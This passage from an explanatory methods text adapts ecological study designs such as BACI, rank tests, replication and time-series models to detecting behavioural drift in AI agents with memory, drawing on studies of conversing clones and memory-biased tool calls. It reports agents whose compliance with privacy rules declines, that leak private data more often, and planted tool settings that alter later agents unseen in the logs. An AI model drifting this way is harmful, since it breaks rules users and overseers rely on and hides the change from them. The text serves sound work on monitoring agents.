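Suppose that the company has four control agents, and that their compliance changed by −6, −2, −9 and −3 points while the memory agent's changed by −14. The controls lost 5 points on average, so the estimated effect is −9. To see whether this is unusual, the company divides it by the variation among the controls:

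t = (impact change − mean control change) / (s × √(1 + 1/k))

Here k is the number of controls and s is the standard deviation of their changes, which is 3.2 points. This gives t = −2.5. If the changes are normally distributed, an agent unaffected by its memory would fall this far below the controls about 4% of the time. Underwood uses an analysis of variance, and in this simple case its F ratio is the square of t.

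The test is weak when there are few controls. Underwood analyzes simulated counts of animals in mud near a new factory outfall, with two control mudflats and four sampling dates in each period. The mean square for the outfall's change relative to the controls is about 210 times the mean square for the controls' changes relative to each other. With only two controls, this ratio has to exceed 161 to be significant at the 5% level, so even an effect this large is only just significant. With ten controls, a ratio of 5.1 would be enough.

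If the controls show no detectable differences in how they changed, Underwood allows a more powerful test, which compares the change at the outfall with the scatter among mud samples taken on the same day. But two controls can easily diverge without a test detecting it. Relying on this comparison is especially risky for agents, because the scatter among one day's probes does not measure how much agents vary from week to week.

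The asymmetrical design can also detect an agent that has become erratic without becoming worse on average. If the memory agent's compliance swings between 95% and 65% from week to week while the controls stay within a few points of their usual level, its average may hardly change, but it will vary much more over time than the controls do.

A company cannot assume that a change in how often an agent leaks private data is harmless because it falls within the range of the controls' ordinary fluctuations. Underwood regards such changes as no cause for concern in natural populations, because those are resilient enough to cope with them. If all the company's agents leak more in some months than in others, a memory agent that does no worse than the others may still be unacceptable.

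### The rank argument

The company can avoid assuming a normal distribution by looking only at ranks. Suppose it has one memory agent and 19 controls, and the memory agent's compliance fell more than any control's. If the memory had no effect, and nothing else set this agent apart, each of the 20 agents was equally likely to have the largest fall, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

With k controls, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/(k + 1). With four controls, it cannot go below 0.2, even if the memory agent's compliance falls to zero. A two-sided test, which also counts unusually large improvements, needs 39 controls to reach 0.05. Underwood advises accepting more false alarms when a missed harm would be worse than a false alarm. By that reasoning, nine controls and a p-value of 0.10 might be enough for the company to switch the memory off while it investigates.

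The same reasoning works with several impact units. Zheng and colleagues used exact permutation tests in their conversation experiment. In their community-grants scenario, all eight runs with conversation showed more change than any of the five runs without it. Of the 1,287 ways to choose eight runs out of 13, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. Another comparison had only three runs on each side, which allows 20 possible divisions and a two-sided p-value no lower than 0.10. They got exactly 0.10 in both scenarios and presented the result as exploratory.

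The rank argument depends on exchangeability, which means that if the memory had no effect, swapping the labels "memory agent" and "control" among the agents would not change the probability of any set of results. This is stronger than parallel trends because it concerns the whole distribution of the changes, not only their averages.

Suppose the company gives the memory agent a quarter as many probes as each control. The memory agent's score then varies twice as much by chance. Even if the memory has no effect and sampling is the only source of variation, the memory agent will have the largest fall in score of the 20 agents about 19% of the time.

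Exchangeability does not require the agents to be independent, so a model update that affects all 20 equally does not violate it. But if the 19 controls share a folder of notes and therefore always change together, while the memory agent works alone, the memory agent will rank below all the others half of the time. The correct p-value for that result is then 1/2.

How the impact agent is chosen also matters. Underwood warns that when studies of oil spills compare coral reef patches with and without oil, a patch may have escaped the oil because it lies deeper or has different currents. Depth and currents also affect how much coral grows there. Likewise, a department that volunteers for the memory trial may have unusual customers or an unusually attentive manager. If the company instead picks one of the 20 agents at random, exchangeability holds at the time of the pick, and the company only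 has to keep later conditions equal.

### Whether clones make the before period unnecessary

Random assignment suggests a more radical argument, that BACI is needed only in fields that cannot copy what they study. A company can make as many copies of an agent as it likes and randomly choose which ones receive the memory. Random assignment removes the prior differences between groups that a before period exists to correct for, so a before period adds nothing when the agents are clones.

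The argument is largely right for clones made at the moment of the impact. Clones start out identical, whereas patients in a randomised trial differ from one another, so their groups start out equal only on average. Randomisation still matters for the clones' surroundings, such as the server, the time slot and the order of the runs. In the earlier example of the study whose servers slowed down, the version with memory always ran first, and identical starting states could not correct for that.

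With fresh clones, a before measurement can even do harm if the analyst subtracts it. Let ρ be the correlation, across agents, between their scores before and after. If scores vary equally in both periods, the variance of each estimate, relative to a simple control-impact comparison, is as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Control-impact | Difference-in-differences: 2(1 − ρ) | Covariance adjustment: 1 − ρ² |
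|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh clones) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

For fresh clones, subtracting the before score doubles the variance. If agents have lasting differences, subtracting it can reduce the variance, by about four fifths when the before and after scores have a correlation of 0.9.

Christie and colleagues used real ecological data to check how much the choice of design matters. They collected 49 data sets from randomised and non-randomised BACI studies, covering 1,036 responses, such as the abundance of one species. They then imitated weaker designs by leaving out the control sites or the measurements from before the impact.

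Their statistical model treats each estimate as the sum of the true effect, a bias that comes from the design, and random error. For each design, it estimates the standard deviation of the bias across responses:

| Design | Randomised data | Non-randomised data |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after | 0.773 | 0.645 |
| Control-impact | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| BACI with covariance adjustment | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| BACI with difference-in-differences | 0.029 | 0.017 |

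The numbers are on a logarithmic scale, so a bias of 0.773 means the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 2.2, and a bias of 0.091 means an error of about 10%. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the typical bias of a before-after study was as large as the typical effect it was supposed to measure.

In the randomised data, adding a before period made almost no difference when the analysis used covariance adjustment. Estimates with and without the before period had a correlation of 0.995, because random assignment leaves only a small starting gap to correct and both estimates use the same measurements from after the impact. Difference-in-differences did slightly worse, which Christie and colleagues attribute to the noise that subtraction probably adds. The noise was large in individual cases. In 69% of the randomised responses, the difference-in-differences and control-impact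 estimates differed by more than a factor of two, and in 32% they had opposite signs, although their confidence intervals almost always overlapped.

The non-randomised figures are less certain. The true effects are unknown, so the model estimates bias largely from disagreements between designs and could miss a bias that two designs share. Christie and colleagues say that only randomised experiments could verify their assumptions. The uncertainty ranges of the three designs with controls also overlap. The study's data may exaggerate the bias of simple designs, because ecologists may have chosen BACI where they expected simpler designs to be biased. Even so, the much larger gap between before-after studies and all the other designs would probably remain.

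### Choosing what the control experiences

Even with perfect copies, a researcher has to decide what the control copies do while the others receive the impact. The tool-drift study by Dabas and colleagues (May 2026), which uses a control-impact design, shows how much this decision matters. In each of its 105 scenarios, an agent has to make one professional tool call in which some settings are critical, such as how thoroughly to validate data. The scenarios cover five personal traits, including impatience and extreme thrift, in seven fields, including healthcare and finance.

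Each scenario has one set of memories that reflects the trait and one neutral set. The neutral memories describe equally mundane episodes from the user's life, in the same format and at the same length and level of detail. The researchers checked the final sets by hand. The control agents therefore differ from the exposed agents only in that their memories don't reflect the trait.

A critical setting counts as degraded if the agent chooses a worse value than it did without memories. Some settings degraded even with neutral memories, partly because an agent may choose a different value on a second attempt. Dabas and colleagues subtract the degradation rate with neutral memories from the rate with biased memories, which leaves an effect of 33 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. If they had compared biased memories only with no memories, they would have attributed the random variation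 to the trait as well.

The biased memories differed from the neutral ones in more than the trait they expressed. The language model that wrote the memories had access to the request and the tool's options, so a memory about impatience might contain the word "quick" when "quick" was also a possible setting. To separate the trait from the vocabulary, the researchers gave agents biased memories written for other scenarios with the same trait. The effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4, so more than half of the effect on GPT-5.4 depended on how closely the memories fitted the task.

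In the main experiment, Dabas and colleagues put the memories directly into the agent's instructions. In a more natural setup, a simulated user revealed the preferences over several conversations, and one of three common memory systems selected what to store. The drift persisted, and the systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about holidays or novels could be stored as a general preference.

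Zheng and colleagues show how a stricter control can change the interpretation of a result. Clones that talked with a partner changed their questionnaire answers more than silent clones did, but the talking clones also produced a lot of text, while the silent ones produced none. The researchers therefore added clones that reasoned privately about the same budget problem, with the same number of model calls and the same rules for storing memories, but no partner.

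| Comparison | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation minus silence | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Private reasoning minus silence | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Conversation minus private reasoning | 0.23 (p = 0.14) | 0.20 (p = 0.39) |

About three quarters of the change also appeared in clones that had nobody to talk to. The rest may be an effect of conversation, but with eight runs against five it could also be chance. The silent clones are the right control for testing whether an agent that has worked in a group still behaves like a fresh copy, while testing whether the other agents caused the change requires the clones that reasoned alone.

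### When a before period still helps

Random assignment balances groups on average, but a single assignment can be badly unbalanced when there are few agents. If a company has six agents with different histories and gives memory to three of them at random, there are 20 ways to choose the three, and two of those put the three weakest agents in the same group. The groups therefore start as far apart as they can be in one trial out of ten. The company can detect this from the before scores, but it does better to use those scores in advance, pairing agents with similar scores and tossing a coin within each pair. Covariance adjustment is less reliable here because six agents are too few to estimate the slope well.

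Clones can also diverge before the impact begins. Suppose the company makes ten clones in January, lets each build up its own memory, and connects half of them to a shared message channel in March. By then one clone may have spent weeks on angry customers and another on routine questions. Probes from January and February show how far the clones have diverged and how much their scores fluctuate. Alternatively, the company could pick one agent in March and copy it ten times. The copies would start out identical, with the same two months of history, but the result might not hold for an agent with a different history.

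A before period can also expose mistakes in the setup. Clones that have not yet been treated differently should score the same, apart from random variation, and if they do not, something else differs between the groups. In the exam-question study described earlier, a trial run with memory switched off in both versions would have exposed the mismatched scoring code before the experiment began.

If the company cannot copy its agent, it has no clones to assign, so Christie and colleagues' results for non-randomised designs are the relevant ones. In those results, a before period did seem to help, though less than a control did. The company should choose several controls before it sees any results from after the switch, and check that the gaps between them and the memory agent were steady in the weeks before the switch. If it can have only a control or a before period, Christie and colleagues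 recommend the control.

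## What counts as a replicate

An analyst judges whether an effect is bigger than chance would produce by comparing it with a measure of random variation. That measure shrinks as she collects more observations, so she has to decide what counts as a separate observation. A replicate is an independent instance of the thing she is making a claim about. A company that sends 10,000 probes to one memory agent has 10,000 answers, but they all come from one agent with one history.

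### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists used to mistake such repeated samples for replicates quite often. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gave the name pseudoreplication to testing for a treatment effect when only one unit received the treatment or when the units were not independent of each other. He found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, found it in 12% of 119 more recent field experiments. Their first reading put the figure at 29%, but it fell after they asked the experimenters for details, partly because some papers had described their designs unclearly.

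For Heffner and colleagues, a true replicate is the smallest unit that receives a treatment independently of the others. If a biologist adds nutrients to a tank and takes twenty water samples from it, the replicate is the tank. If a company switches on memory for an agent and sends it a thousand probes, the replicate is the agent. Hurlbert distinguished four forms of the mistake, and all of them are easy to make with agents:

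| Form | What the researcher does | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Treats many samples from one unit as many units | Compares 1,000 probes of one memory agent with 1,000 of one control, as if they came from 2,000 agents |
| Temporal | Treats repeated measurements of one unit as many units | Counts 60 daily scores of one agent as 60 agents |
| Sacrificial | Has several units per treatment, but pools their samples | Pools the probes of five memory agents and ignores how much the five differ |
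| Implicit | Runs no test, but presents the difference as significant | Plots two agents' scores with error bars that do not overlap and calls the gap significant |

Units can also influence each other. Hurlbert's *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004) returns to an example with several aquaria per treatment, where all the aquaria in one treatment share circulating water. A pathogen that enters one tank soon reaches every tank in that treatment and none in the other, and the analyst sees what looks like a consistent effect in many replicates. Agents that share a folder of notes are like tanks that share water. The connection may be hard to see. Wang's *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes how settings left in a shared list of tools can change another agent's behaviour in a later session, while ordinary logs show only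 a successful tool call.

In the same reply, Hurlbert corrected the first line of his 1984 abstract, which had implied that any test on an unreplicated experiment is pseudoreplication. The mistake is a mismatch between the analysis and the design, so a test on an unreplicated experiment can be valid. Suppose a farmer gives ten plots ten different amounts of fertiliser. No amount has a replicate, but the scatter of the yields around a fitted line measures the random variation, so he can test whether the line slopes. A laboratory could likewise give ten clones memories of ten different sizes and test whether compliance falls as the memory grows.

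### Rerunning history

Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker wrote their 1986 paper as a reply to Hurlbert, who had objected that successive samples from one site are bound to be correlated and cannot serve as replicates. Their answer depends on distinguishing the catch in the nets, the fish present, and the process mean.

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues define the process mean as the average path across imagined reruns of history, each with the same seasons and currents but different chance events. An ecologist sees only one of these paths and has to infer the average from it.

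That inference is possible only if the process's deviations from its mean are almost unrelated when they are far apart in time, so that a long record of one path covers the same range of outcomes as many short reruns would. Statisticians call such a process ergodic. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues suspected that this holds for many species near a discharge in the open ocean, because the sea is large and mixes well, but they were not confident.

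An agent with memory is a much less promising case, because memory can preserve the effects of early events. Suppose that in its first week an agent meets an angry caller and, in half of all possible reruns, stores a note to give callers what they ask for. It then follows the privacy rule in 70% of probes if it has the note and 90% if it doesn't. The process mean is 80%, but no single run settles there. A company that monitors its one agent for a year will find either 70% or 90%, with a small margin of error, and further monitoring will not reveal the other possibility. Wang's experiments suggest that such lasting effects are plausible. Preferences that he planted in agents were still fully effective after ten turns, the longest interval he tested, in every model that he checked for persistence.

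Researchers can carry out this thought experiment with agents. They save the agent's state at the starting date, restore it twenty times, and run each copy through the same period with fresh random draws. The average of the copies at each date estimates the process mean, and the spread between them shows how much single histories vary around it.

Researchers first have to decide what stays fixed. If they replay recorded customer messages, every copy of the agent gets the same messages, but the customers can't react to its replies. If they simulate the customers with another model, the customers can react, but the result is about simulated customers. The copies also need some source of randomness to differ. Zheng and colleagues found that three of their runs gave identical answers to a budget question at temperature 0, both before and after, because nothing had happened to the agents and nothing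 in the procedure was random. Those three runs contain no more information about random variation than one.

### This agent, or agents of this kind

If a company wants to know whether its own agent drifted, the replicates are reruns of that agent or, if it cannot rerun the agent, well-separated dates in a long record. If a laboratory wants to know whether agents of that kind drift, the replicates are agents that started separately and have different instructions, customers and histories.

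Suppose the laboratory takes one customer-service agent and reruns its first six months 20 times with memory and 20 times without. Compliance is 8 points lower with memory, with a standard error of 1 point. This is good evidence that memory makes this agent drift with these customers, but the 40 runs count as only one case when judging customer-service agents in general. Suppose the effect of memory varies between agents with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the laboratory studies ten agents, each with and without memory, the standard error of the average effect is at least 6/√10, or 1.9 points, however many times it reruns each one.

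Stewart-Oaten compared impact assessment to asking whether smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer, not whether smoking causes cancer. Murtaugh (2001), in *On Rejection Rates of Paired Intervention Analysis*, quotes this comparison from a 1996 chapter and objects that many ecologists who use the design interpret their results more broadly. He adds that even the narrow conclusion depends on an untestable assumption about how the treated unit would have behaved without the treatment. He is right about a lake, but a company that can rerun its agent without the memory can observe that behavior, at least under replayed conditions.

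### Serial correlation

When reruns are impossible, dates have to serve as replicates, but scores on neighbouring dates are often similar. For example, a note that an agent stores on Monday can lower its score on Tuesday and Wednesday too. Serial correlation measures this similarity. The lag-one correlation r is the correlation between each day's value and the next day's.

Suppose the company records the gap between its memory agent and its control on 60 consecutive days, and r is 0.6. If each day depends on the past only through the day before, a long series carries about as much information about its average as a smaller number of independent days:

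effective number = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) = 60 × 0.4 / 1.6 = 15

The ordinary standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(60/15) = 2, which makes the t statistic twice as large as it should be. A test that should raise a false alarm in 5% of cases then does so in about a third. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues (1986) give the inflation factor for the t statistic as √((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The factor stays at 2 whether the series covers 60 days or 600, so the company has to correct for it. Testing more often does not remove the need for a correction. Measuring the gap every hour for 60 days would give 1,440 values, but the correlation between neighbouring hours would be about 0.98, so the effective number would still be about 15. Hourly testing would average out more of the random variation between probes, but it would not give the company more history to learn from.

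The correction is uncertain because sixty days determine r only to within about 0.2 either way, so the effective number could be anywhere from about 7 to 26. The company can average neighbouring days into weekly values, which are closer to independent, or fit a model that includes the correlation. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb: a t value above 3 remains significant if the correlation is below 0.2, because such a correlation inflates t by a factor of at most 1.22. They insist that a statistical check must be combined with knowledge of the system. In their 1992 paper, they point out that a single year of data cannot reveal a correlation caused by differences between years. Similarly, two months of daily scores cannot show how an agent changes when it consolidates its memory once a quarter.

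### Clustering

Agents that work together can resemble each other, just as neighbouring days do. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between their groups. An ICC of 0 means that members of a group are no more alike than agents from different groups, and an ICC of 1 means that they are identical.

Suppose a laboratory has 64 agents in groups of 8, and the ICC of their scores is 0.5. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average:

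design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × ICC = 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5

The 64 agents therefore count as 64/4.5, or about 14, independent agents. Making the groups larger hardly helps. Eight groups of 100 agents count as about 16 independent agents, and 16 is the limit for eight groups of any size when the ICC is 0.5. Splitting the 64 agents into 16 groups of 4 raises the effective number to about 26. The simplest safe analysis is to average the scores within each group and treat the averages as the data.

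### Which test to use

The choice of test matters less than the choice of replicate, but the wrong test can still produce false alarms or hide real drift. The standard t test, the Welch t test and the randomisation test all divide the change in the average gap by an estimate of its random variation, or do something equivalent. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues (1992) derived a large-sample formula for how these tests behave when the variation differs between the two periods. The table applies it to a company with 10 weeks of data before the switch and 50 weeks after. Each test is meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases.

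| Standard deviation of the weekly gap | Standard t test and randomisation test | Welch t test |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both periods | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as large before the switch | about 20% | about 5% |
| Twice as large after the switch | about 0.3% | about 5% |

The standard t test goes wrong because it pools the two periods into one estimate of the noise, which the longer period dominates. If the short period is noisier, the estimate is too small and the test detects effects that do not exist. If the long period is noisier, the estimate is too large and the test misses real effects.

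The randomisation test, which Carpenter and other ecologists recommended for this kind of data in 1989, needs no assumptions in an experiment, where the researcher assigns units to treatments at random. Nobody assigns dates to "before" and "after" at random, so here the test has to assume that all the gaps come independently from one distribution. Carpenter's group knew that serial correlation causes false alarms and suggested requiring a p-value below 0.01 to keep the true false-alarm rate under 5%. In simulations with 15 dates in each period, Stewart-Oaten and colleagues found that this safeguard fails once the correlation exceeds 0.3. None of the three tests is valid when successive gaps are strongly correlated.

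The randomisation test is justified again when a laboratory randomly assigns clones to memory or no memory. The test checks whether memory made any difference, including to how much the agents vary.

### How often paired tests raise false alarms

Murtaugh tried the randomisation test on 154 pairs of real ecological time series. In 61 of the pairs, nobody had disturbed either unit, so he pretended that an intervention had taken place at the midpoint. At the 5% level, the test found an effect in 12 of these pairs (20%), and in 15% after a correction for serial correlation. In the 93 pairs where one unit really had received an intervention, it found an effect in 30%, which is not much more often than in the undisturbed pairs.

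Murtaugh blames the assumption that two undisturbed units would have moved in parallel. He proposed a test that also allows for each unit's ordinary movement between periods, which he estimates from the control's averages before and after and the treated unit's average before. His test raised no false alarms in the 61 undisturbed pairs, but it found an effect in only about 15% of the disturbed ones. It treats any starting gap between the two units as movement over time, so it can rarely detect an effect when the units start at different levels. Murtaugh concluded that ecologists with only a single pair may do best to rely on graphs, expert judgement and common sense.

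Stewart-Oaten, who published a comment on this work in 2003, had already argued with his co-authors in 1986 against relying on graphs alone, an approach Hurlbert had also recommended. A graph used to justify a conclusion needs as many assumptions as a test does, and readers are less likely to notice them. The 1986 method also includes checks that Murtaugh's survey did not apply before testing, such as looking for trends in the gap during the before period. If one of two lakes really did change relative to the other, a test that reports a changed gap is correct about the gap. But for a company that wants to know whether memory caused a change, the result is still a false alarm if something else caused it.

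The 20% figure is less precise than it looks, because Murtaugh's pairs are not independent either. Of the 61 undisturbed pairs, 42 compare seven Wisconsin lakes with each other in every combination, once for chlorophyll and once for acidity. One small lake, Trout Bog, appears in 8 of the 12 false alarms. The survey shows that undisturbed units can drift apart, so relying on a single pair is risky, but it does not establish how often this happens in general.

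A company can measure the false positive rate for its own agents by taking pairs that both lack memory, inventing a switching date and running its usual test. With 100 separate pairs of clones, a sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in about five. Finding effects in 20 pairs would mean that the company's scores move more than the test allows for. Using every combination of a few agents would repeat Murtaugh's problem, because the pairs would share agents.

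### Clones that talk to each other

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is an example of careful replication with agents. Each run started with eight clones of Qwen3-122B, which played members of a committee that had to divide either a $10 million community grant or a $5 million workforce budget among five purposes. In the main condition, the researchers split the clones into two groups of four and gave half of the clones one private briefing and the other half a different one. In each of 30 rounds, the clones paired up within their groups for a six-turn conversation, and the software then updated their memories.

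Every clone filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the 30 rounds. The questionnaire scores each of five traits from 1 to 5, and the drift score is the sum of the absolute changes in those scores.

| Briefing | Between the questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Drift, community grant | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different briefings | Conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
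| None | Conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Two different briefings | Private reasoning | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Two different briefings | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Zheng and colleagues also ran a version in which all eight clones shared one briefing and could talk to anyone. They draw no causal conclusion from it because both the briefings and the network differ from the main condition. The effects of 0.92 and 0.91 come from their main comparison, between clones that had the same briefings but did or did not talk. Private reasoning produced about three quarters of that effect.

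### Why unsigned drift is never zero

The clones that read a briefing and then did nothing still had drift scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. In the community-grant scenario, 23 of the 24 clones that received no briefing and did nothing scored differently on at least one trait the second time.

Suppose a clone scores 3.5 on some trait in four sittings out of five and 4.0 in the fifth, purely by chance. Two sittings then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), by half a point. Rises and falls are equally common, so the average signed change is zero, but the average unsigned change is 0.16. Over five such traits, this adds up to a noise floor of 0.8, about the same as the score of the silent clones in the experiment.

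Adding more clones makes the estimate of the floor more precise but does not lower the floor. Researchers can lower it by giving each clone the questionnaire several times in each period and averaging the answers before taking the difference, provided that the repetition does not change the clone. They can also remove the randomness, as Zheng and colleagues did when they repeated the questionnaire at temperature 0.

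Subtracting the floor is necessary, but it understates real change. If the random differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the floor is 0.80. A real shift of 1 raises the average unsigned change only to 1.17, so subtracting the floor leaves 0.37. Some clones that truly moved up score lower the second time by chance, which partly hides the shift. This may help explain why the effect of conversation was larger at temperature 0 (1.2 and 1.1) than in the main experiment.

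The floor also differs greatly between models. When Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison on several others, silent clones drifted by 0.39 with GPT-4.1-mini in the community-grant scenario and by 4.15 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Completely random answers would give 5.67. A researcher who compared raw drift scores would conclude that GLM-4.7-Flash is the least stable of these models over time, but most of its score comes from ordinary randomness, and the experiment cannot show how conversation affects it.

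### The run as the unit

Zheng and colleagues average the drift of the eight clones in a run and treat the run as the replicate, because clones in one run share a history. They also publish p-values from an earlier analysis that counted every clone separately, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters:

| Comparison | Scenario | p-value, clones as replicates | p-value, runs as replicates |
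|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or silence, both with briefings | Community grant | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Briefings or no briefing, both silent | Community grant | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| Conversation with briefings, or nothing at all | Workforce budget | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Conversation with simpler memory, or nothing at all | Community grant | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |

The main result remains significant. It does not depend on the permutation test either, since a Welch test on the published run averages gives t values of 5.5 and 4.9 in the two scenarios. The other three results are no longer significant at the 5% level, and the largest discrepancy is in the last row.

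That last comparison comes from a check in which the software stored plain excerpts of the conversations instead of notes extracted by a model. It had three runs on each side, and there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so its p-value cannot fall below 0.10. The minimum is 2/20 because swapping the labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, and a two-sided test counts both divisions. With four runs on each side the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008. Putting 8,000 clones in each run would not lower these limits. A Welch test on the six run averages gives about 0.04, but with three values on each side it relies heavily on the assumption that the averages are normally distributed.

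The paper's title says that interaction "breaks replicate independence", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that interaction changes the clones. If talking made clones in a run resemble each other, the ICC of their drift scores should be high in the conversation runs, but it was −0.08 in one scenario and 0.03 in the other. The highest value, 0.13, came from silent clones in the community-grant scenario. At that value, 40 clones would count as 21 independent replicates. All these estimates come from five or eight runs, so they are very imprecise. The clones that talked about the community grant became more extraverted in all eight runs, but a shift shared by every run is an average effect of the treatment and does not show that clones within a run depend on each other. The drift score also ignores direction, so it could miss a group whose members all moved the same way.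 The wording of the clones' stated beliefs did become more alike within the groups that talked.

Even with the low ICC, treating the run as the replicate is safer than going back to counting clones. Hurlbert warns against pooling units because a test finds no difference between them, which he considers a form of sacrificial pseudoreplication. He names a 1997 book by Underwood among three that in effect recommend it. A test on eight runs can easily miss a dependence that matters. In this experiment, the main effect is still clear when the run is the replicate.

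For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one replicate, however many runs it has. In a first comparison of five further models, conversation increased drift in all five when the researchers averaged the two scenarios. If the effect were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance once in 32 times. Larger follow-up tests with eight runs against five found clear effects in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, an effect in one scenario for Llama-4-Scout, and almost none for GPT-4.1-mini. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and these models were not a random sample from a larger population. Zheng and colleagues gave the second questionnaire right after the last round, so they measured a change caused by the clones' history but did not show that it lasts.

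## Slow change without a starting date

Zheng and colleagues knew when their clones started talking because they had set up the conversations. Drift in a working agent rarely has such a clear starting date. The agent may store a note after its first task and reread it during its second, so drift can begin before anyone thinks of measuring it. BACI needs a dated event that divides the before period from the after period. Smokorowski and Randall (2017) explain in *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs* that Green's 1979 handbook made the choice of design depend on whether biologists know when and where the impact occurs. If the impact began before the monitoring did, biologists can only compare the affected site with a control.

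To illustrate the problem, suppose the company's memory agent loses one point of compliance a week relative to its control, with no random variation. The company compares the six weeks before some date with the six weeks after it.

| When the decline happens | Gap before the date | Gap after the date | BACI estimate | Loss by the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It starts at the date | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6 | −3.5 | −6 |
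| It starts six weeks before the date | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6 | −7, −8, −9, −10, −11, −12 | −6 | −12 |
| It ends before monitoring begins | −12 in every week | −12 in every week | 0 | −12 |

If the decline starts on the date that separates the before and after periods, BACI estimates the average loss over the after period, which is little more than half the loss the agent has reached by the end. With only two weeks on each side, the estimate would be −1.5 points, and ordinary weekly variation of about 3 points would hide it.

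If the decline starts six weeks before the date, BACI attributes 6 points of it to that date, although nothing happened then, and misses the other 6. The estimate also depends on how long the company monitored the agents, since two-week periods would give −2 and four-week periods −4. Ecologists would normally exclude a species whose gap already had a trend before the impact, because the trend violates additivity. A company that followed this rule would exclude the agents that had drifted.

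If the decline is over before monitoring begins, BACI finds nothing.

### Fitting the shape of the change

Ecologists often study gradual effects, such as fish populations growing in a new marine reserve. *Progressive-Change BACIPS* (Thiault and colleagues, 2017) extends the paired design to such cases. The analyst still subtracts the control site's value from the impact site's on every date, but then fits several curves to the differences and selects the one the data best support, instead of comparing two averages. A post on the Methods Blog (2017) gives the example of growing tourism in an ancient Chilean forest. The impact itself builds up slowly there, as an agent's memory does.

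The method has four standard shapes. The formulas below are common choices for them, where t is the number of weeks since the date, L is the final change, h is the time when half of that change has happened, and k sets how abrupt the change is.

| Shape | Change in the gap after t weeks | A possible cause in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | L | It stores one bad note on the first day and retrieves it ever after |
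| Linear | s × t | Every week adds about as many bad notes as the last |
| Asymptotic | L × t / (h + t) | The memory fills up, and new notes start to replace old ones |
| Sigmoid | L × tᵏ / (hᵏ + tᵏ) | Bad notes rarely surface until there are many of them |

A curve with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, so analysts need a score that penalizes extra parameters. A common one is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 for each parameter. A difference of 2 between two curves is weak evidence for the one with the lower score, and a difference of 10 is strong evidence.

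In the company's original example, the twelve weekly gaps averaged +2 before the switch and −6 after it. Fitting a step change to these gaps leaves a sum of squared errors of 112, compared with 195 for a straight decline starting at the switch. Both models have the same number of parameters, and the step model's AIC is 6.6 points lower, so the loss was probably sudden.

A real gradual decline is harder to recognise. With a loss of one point a week and the same weekly scatter, the straight line would be expected to beat the step by only about 2 points of AIC after six weeks, which chance can easily reverse, and by about 11 after twelve weeks. In simulations, Thiault and colleagues also found that their method usually picked the right shape but favoured simpler ones when the data were sparse and the dynamics complex. A short series that favours a step therefore does not show that the company's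 agent changed overnight.

Epidemiologists are more wary of letting the data choose the shape of the change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend that analysts fix the expected shape beforehand, based on what they know about the mechanism. Anyone who tries several shapes and keeps the best one has several chances to mistake noise for an effect. This risk matters most when the question is whether the agent drifted at all, and less when the analyst already knows from other evidence that it did and wants to know how fast. With clones, the analyst can also choose the shape on half of them and estimate the effect on the other half, which removes most of the disagreement.

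### Changes of level and slope

Wauchope, Amano and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Impact Using Time-Series Data*, point out that progressive-change BACIPS allows a trend after the impact but assumes that there was none before it. Interrupted time series analysis, which epidemiologists use for public health measures, allows both. Applied to the weekly gap between two agents, it fits this equation:

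gap = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here T is the number of weeks since the date, negative before it, and X is 0 before the date and 1 after. β₁ is the slope before the date, β₂ is the jump at the date, and β₃ is the change in slope.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute heart problems in Italy, which banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. They expected an abrupt drop and left out β₃ because the acute risk from smoke disappears soon after exposure ends. Admissions fell by about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

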